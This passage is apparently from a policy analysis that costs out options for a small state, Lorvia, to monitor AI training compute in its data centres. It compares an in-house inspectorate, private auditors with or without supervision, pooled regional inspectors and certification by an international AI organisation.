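*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office as badly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

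The US export-control bureau does work closer to Lorvia's. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who runs the bureau, told Congress that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, $122 million, and more cases than its officials could handle. He was asking for 669 positions, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. The request would raise the whole bureau's budget from $235 million to $450 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). But the bureau may need more than money. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that it had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 since 2013.

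Kessler also asked for $11.7 million to add 38 engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 each. That per-person figure is probably the best available guide to what a specialist would cost Lorvia.

Salaries could be a problem too. The British institute pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000) below its senior leaders, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Lorvia needs few AI researchers, because data-centre engineers and forensic accountants can reconcile chip-hours with electricity bills, and they cost less. But the hyperscaler that owns Lorvia's largest data centre may want to hire the same engineers, and can pay more.

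### Who pays for customer checks

When the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in 2024, it estimated that they would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year (Federal Register, 2024). The low estimate assumes 25 firms with 100 new customers each, and the high one assumes 1,837 firms with 1,000 each. Both assume that checking a new customer takes about 20 minutes and costs $39.

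Twenty minutes may be enough for an ordinary account, but it is not enough to find the owner behind a chain of shell companies. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the department had vastly underestimated the burden. The association had a reason to overstate the burden, since its members would have borne it, but the 20-minute figure gives the complaint some support.

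Even the high estimate averages only about $93,000 per firm. That would be a negligible expense for a company that rents out 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour and takes in about $350 million a year, but it might matter to a small reseller. The department left out what foreign resellers, including any in Lorvia, would spend on their own checks, because that cost would fall on foreigners.

The department put the American government's own cost at $409,200, assuming two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications. At the stated hourly rate, that comes to $1,023,000. The published total matches four hours per official per notification, not ten. Reading reports is cheap at either figure. At 20 hours per report, Lorvia's 34 largest training runs would take 680 hours, less than half of one official's working year.

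Using the provider's existing records lowers the total cost of monitoring, because nobody has to collect the data twice. Making developers pay for their audits only shifts the cost, since the auditor's time costs the same whoever pays. If the developers are foreign, Lorvia gains at their expense. But local start-ups and universities rent chips from the same data centres, and would probably bear part of the cost through higher prices.

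### Three options for Lorvia

Lorvia could build its own inspectorate, delegate without supervision, or delegate and keep a small unit that collates reports and commissions back-checks. The comparison below rests on these assumptions, most of which are guesses:

- A public specialist costs $300,000 a year, close to the American figure.
- Lorvia's chips complete 34 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year, the most they could. Auditing a run takes two specialists two weeks, and a private firm charges $40,000 for it.
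- Each provider spends $100,000 a year on customer checks and usage reports under every option.
- An inspectorate needs eight people regardless of the number of data centres, plus two for each data centre, who also audit its training runs.
- A supervisory unit needs three officials, plus one for every three data centres. It pays outside experts to repeat seven audits a year. Without supervision, one official files the reports.
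- One training run in 50 breaks the rules.

| | Own inspectorate | Delegation without supervision | Delegation with a small unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public staff | 14 people, $4.20m | 1 person, $0.30m | 4 people, $1.20m |
| Private audits | None | $1.36m | $1.36m |
| Providers' checks and reports | $0.30m | $0.30m | $0.30m |
| Back-checks | None | None | $0.28m |
| Total cost per year | $4.50m | $1.96m | $3.14m |
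| Violations left unreported (assumed) | 20% | 80% | 30% |

The bottom row is loosely based on Gujarat, where auditors hid nearly nine in ten violations of the dust limit until the rules changed. It assumes that supervision works less well for AI.

Unsupervised delegation saves Lorvia about $2.5 million a year overall compared with an inspectorate. If the companies pay for the audits, the treasury appears to save $3.9 million, but $1.36 million of that is a cost moved to the companies. Adding a supervisory unit reduces the overall saving to about $1.4 million.

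Unsupervised delegation is the cheapest option until Lorvia counts the cost of the violations it misses. Lorvia would have 0.68 violations a year on these assumptions, and supervision would bring to light half of them that would otherwise stay hidden. The unit therefore pays for itself if each unreported violation costs Lorvia more than:

$1.18 million ÷ (0.68 × 0.5) ≈ $3.5 million

An inspectorate costs another $1.36 million and uncovers only another tenth of the violations, so it is worth having only if each unreported violation costs more than:

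$1.36 million ÷ (0.68 × 0.1) = $20 million

For comparison, Lorvia's 28,000 chips earn about $9.4 million a week at $2 an hour each. If Lorvia's partners responded to a hidden violation by making it close its data centres for a week, delegation with a small unit would be the best option, but the inspectorate would be best if the closure lasted three weeks.

### What changes the ranking

Supervision is worth paying for only if the chance of being caught is high enough to deter auditors from filing false reports. With the expert back-checks in the table, the chance of catching a false report is 18 percent, which is enough to make honest reporting more profitable. If Lorvia saves the $280,000 by having its own officials repeat a tenth of the audits instead, the chance falls to 5 percent and false reporting becomes more profitable again. Catching 5 percent of the hidden violations would lower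 the share of violations that go unreported only from 80 percent to 76 percent. Lorvia would spend $900,000 a year more than with no supervision and uncover one extra violation about every 37 years.

An inspectorate has high fixed costs, so whether it is cheaper than supervised delegation depends on the number of data centres. With one data centre, an inspectorate would cost about $3.1 million, nearly twice as much as supervised delegation. With 30 data centres of similar size, both would cost about $23 million. Beyond that, the inspectorate would be cheaper because its own staff do each audit for less than a private firm charges.

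Which option is cheaper depends on wages. If a specialist cost Lorvia less than about $164,000 a year, and private audit fees stayed the same, the inspectorate would be cheaper than supervised delegation. Many small states pay their engineers less than that. Such a state might still have to delegate because it couldn't find 14 suitable people, even if it could afford them.

A low training threshold would overturn this comparison. At 10^22 FLOP, Lorvia could have 35,000 runs a year. Auditing all of them at $40,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, nearly three times what the chips earn. Just reading the reports, at 20 hours each, would take about 390 officials. Lorvia could then afford only automatic counts and a small sample of audits, whoever employed the auditors.

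### The smallest competent office

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 posts and gives a fairly full picture of the skills an AI regulator wants, including expertise in chips and training infrastructure, auditing, computer security and law. The office also wants operations staff who can spot inconsistencies and missed deadlines.

Lorvia doesn't need most of these on staff, because it can hire a contractor for a few weeks to retrain a workload classifier or read training code. But its own staff need to be able to tell whether a contractor has done the job properly, which requires two skills.

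Lorvia needs officials with expertise in data-centre engineering and forensic accounting. Given the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity they used, an official with engineering expertise should be able to work out roughly how much training the chips could have done, and notice when a declared total is impossible. Lorvia needs forensic accounting to match customers across three providers' reports and trace payments to an owner. These officials can also choose which audits to repeat and plant errors for auditors to find. Government lawyers from another ministry can draft the contracts and handle sanctions.

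Lorvia needs two people with each skill so that it can still question its monitors if one resigns. It has the four officials this requires, but they may not have the right skills. Lorvia could test them once a year by giving them a month of raw logs, bills and meter readings from one data centre and asking them to calculate the total compute. If they can't do this without help from the provider or the auditor, Lorvia can't independently check what its monitors report.

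The Commission is offering one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. Lorvia should probably avoid such contracts. Customs services that hired private inspectors found it hard to acquire the firms' skills, and an official whose contract is about to end has a reason to please the companies that might hire him next.

### Sharing inspectors or borrowing them

Lorvia could share an inspectorate with its neighbours instead of delegating to private firms. Ten states of its size would have 30 data centres between them. On the assumptions above, a joint inspectorate would need 68 people and cost each state about $2.3 million a year, including the providers' costs. If each state also kept two officials, the cost would rise to about $2.9 million, slightly less than supervised delegation. The estimate leaves out travel and translation, but it suggests that a small state can save about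 as much by pooling public inspectors as by hiring private ones.

The AI Office shows some of the advantages of a regional body, though it supervises AI developers and doesn't inspect data centres for undeclared training. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, a threat Lorvia could hardly make alone. Christoph adds that central enforcement avoids relying on 27 national authorities, whose uneven work has slowed the enforcement of EU privacy law.

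It also shows how slowly such a body can grow. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities has delayed recruitment further. Lorvia and its neighbours might have a worse problem if they were competing for the same data centres, because each country would want the inspectors to be strictest in the others.

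Other countries' AI institutes could help sooner. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. Several of these institutes also belong to a network that is developing shared methods for testing models. If the British institute lent Lorvia two specialists, it would be lending about 2 percent of its technical staff.

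But these institutes have little experience measuring other people's compute, and they rely on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. An institute that wants to see a company's next model may be reluctant to help Lorvia accuse that company of hiding a training run. Borrowed staff may be most useful for training Lorvia's officials and for repeating audits of companies whose models the institute doesn't test.

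### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. To qualify, a state would have to write the agreed rules into its law and show that it could enforce them. Under one version of those rules, the state would license AI companies, training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer, and would have to report customers who trained advanced models.

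The organisation would rely on certified states to enforce its standards. They would refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states chips. Aviation already works similarly. A UN agency audits how each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a state that falls short.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a state usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. If the bans were already in every member's law, the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to make an effort to stop it. The arrangement would still be fragile, because if one important market left, others might follow.

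Under the proposal, the organisation could also monitor companies directly when the state with authority over them asked it to, because smaller states like Lorvia could not be expected to build that capability themselves. Lorvia would then be delegating to a public body in which it had some say.

If Lorvia kept its private monitors, the organisation would have to decide how much their work should count. Forestry offers a partial precedent, since one organisation accredits all of the more than 40 private bodies that certify wood under the Forest Stewardship Council's rules. An AI organisation could likewise accredit compute auditors for every member, so that Lorvia's four officials wouldn't have to judge the auditors' competence alone.

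Accreditation would not show that the auditors had done good work in Lorvia. For that, the organisation could copy the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses whether a country's rules against money laundering achieve 11 defined results. For compute, it could measure:

- the share of the country's known chips that the reports cover
- how often back-checks contradict the auditors
- how many planted errors the auditors find
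- how quickly the state acts on a violation.

An audit that passed an independent back-check could then count as much as a government inspector's, but an untested certificate would be given no weight. Lorvia would have to hold the underlying records itself so that the organisation could repeat the calculation.

Trager and colleagues describe a precedent from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which bars countries from repeating each other's product tests so that they can't use tests to obstruct trade. The same rule in an AI agreement would forbid back-checks. The agreement could instead cap the share of audits that members may repeat.

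Certification would also give Lorvia more to lose, since losing access to new chips could easily cost it more than the $20 million at which an inspectorate became worthwhile in the earlier calculation. But a state that could lose its certificate over an illegal training run would have a strong reason to hide one. The organisation should therefore penalise a state for violations it failed to find or report, but not for those it reported.

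### Sovereignty, secrecy and delay

A government may not want foreign officials in its data centres, or a foreign body judging its laws. Trager and colleagues answer that states would keep their own regulators and could choose how to meet the standards. This is less reassuring for a state that would lose its chip supply if it refused. The most advanced countries might also have more influence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. But Lorvia might still gain some influence by joining, because its data centres already have to follow American export rules on which it has no vote.

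Secrecy is a harder problem. Developers and their home governments will suspect inspectors of spying, and Trager and colleagues accept that states are believed to have used the atomic agency to learn technological secrets. This is one reason they want national regulators to deal with the companies. In Lorvia, where the companies are foreign, the suspicion would fall on Lorvia's regulator and its auditors instead. Working only from bills and meter readings would reduce the suspicion a little, but a compute total can be a commercial secret too.

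The proposal also covers only civilian AI, excluding systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. If a foreign army trained a model in Lorvia's largest data centre, the run could fall outside the certification scheme, even though it is the kind of run a government most wants to hide.

In 2023 Trager and colleagues recommended agreeing on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. World leaders met at Bletchley Park that November, but three years later the organisation does not exist. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin and use their trade rules to draw in the rest. That would be quicker than waiting for every government, but the major players include the home governments of Lorvia's cloud providers. A group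 of small host states could start without them by agreeing on a common format for usage logs and sharing a few back-checkers, but they would have no chips to withhold from anyone who refused to join.
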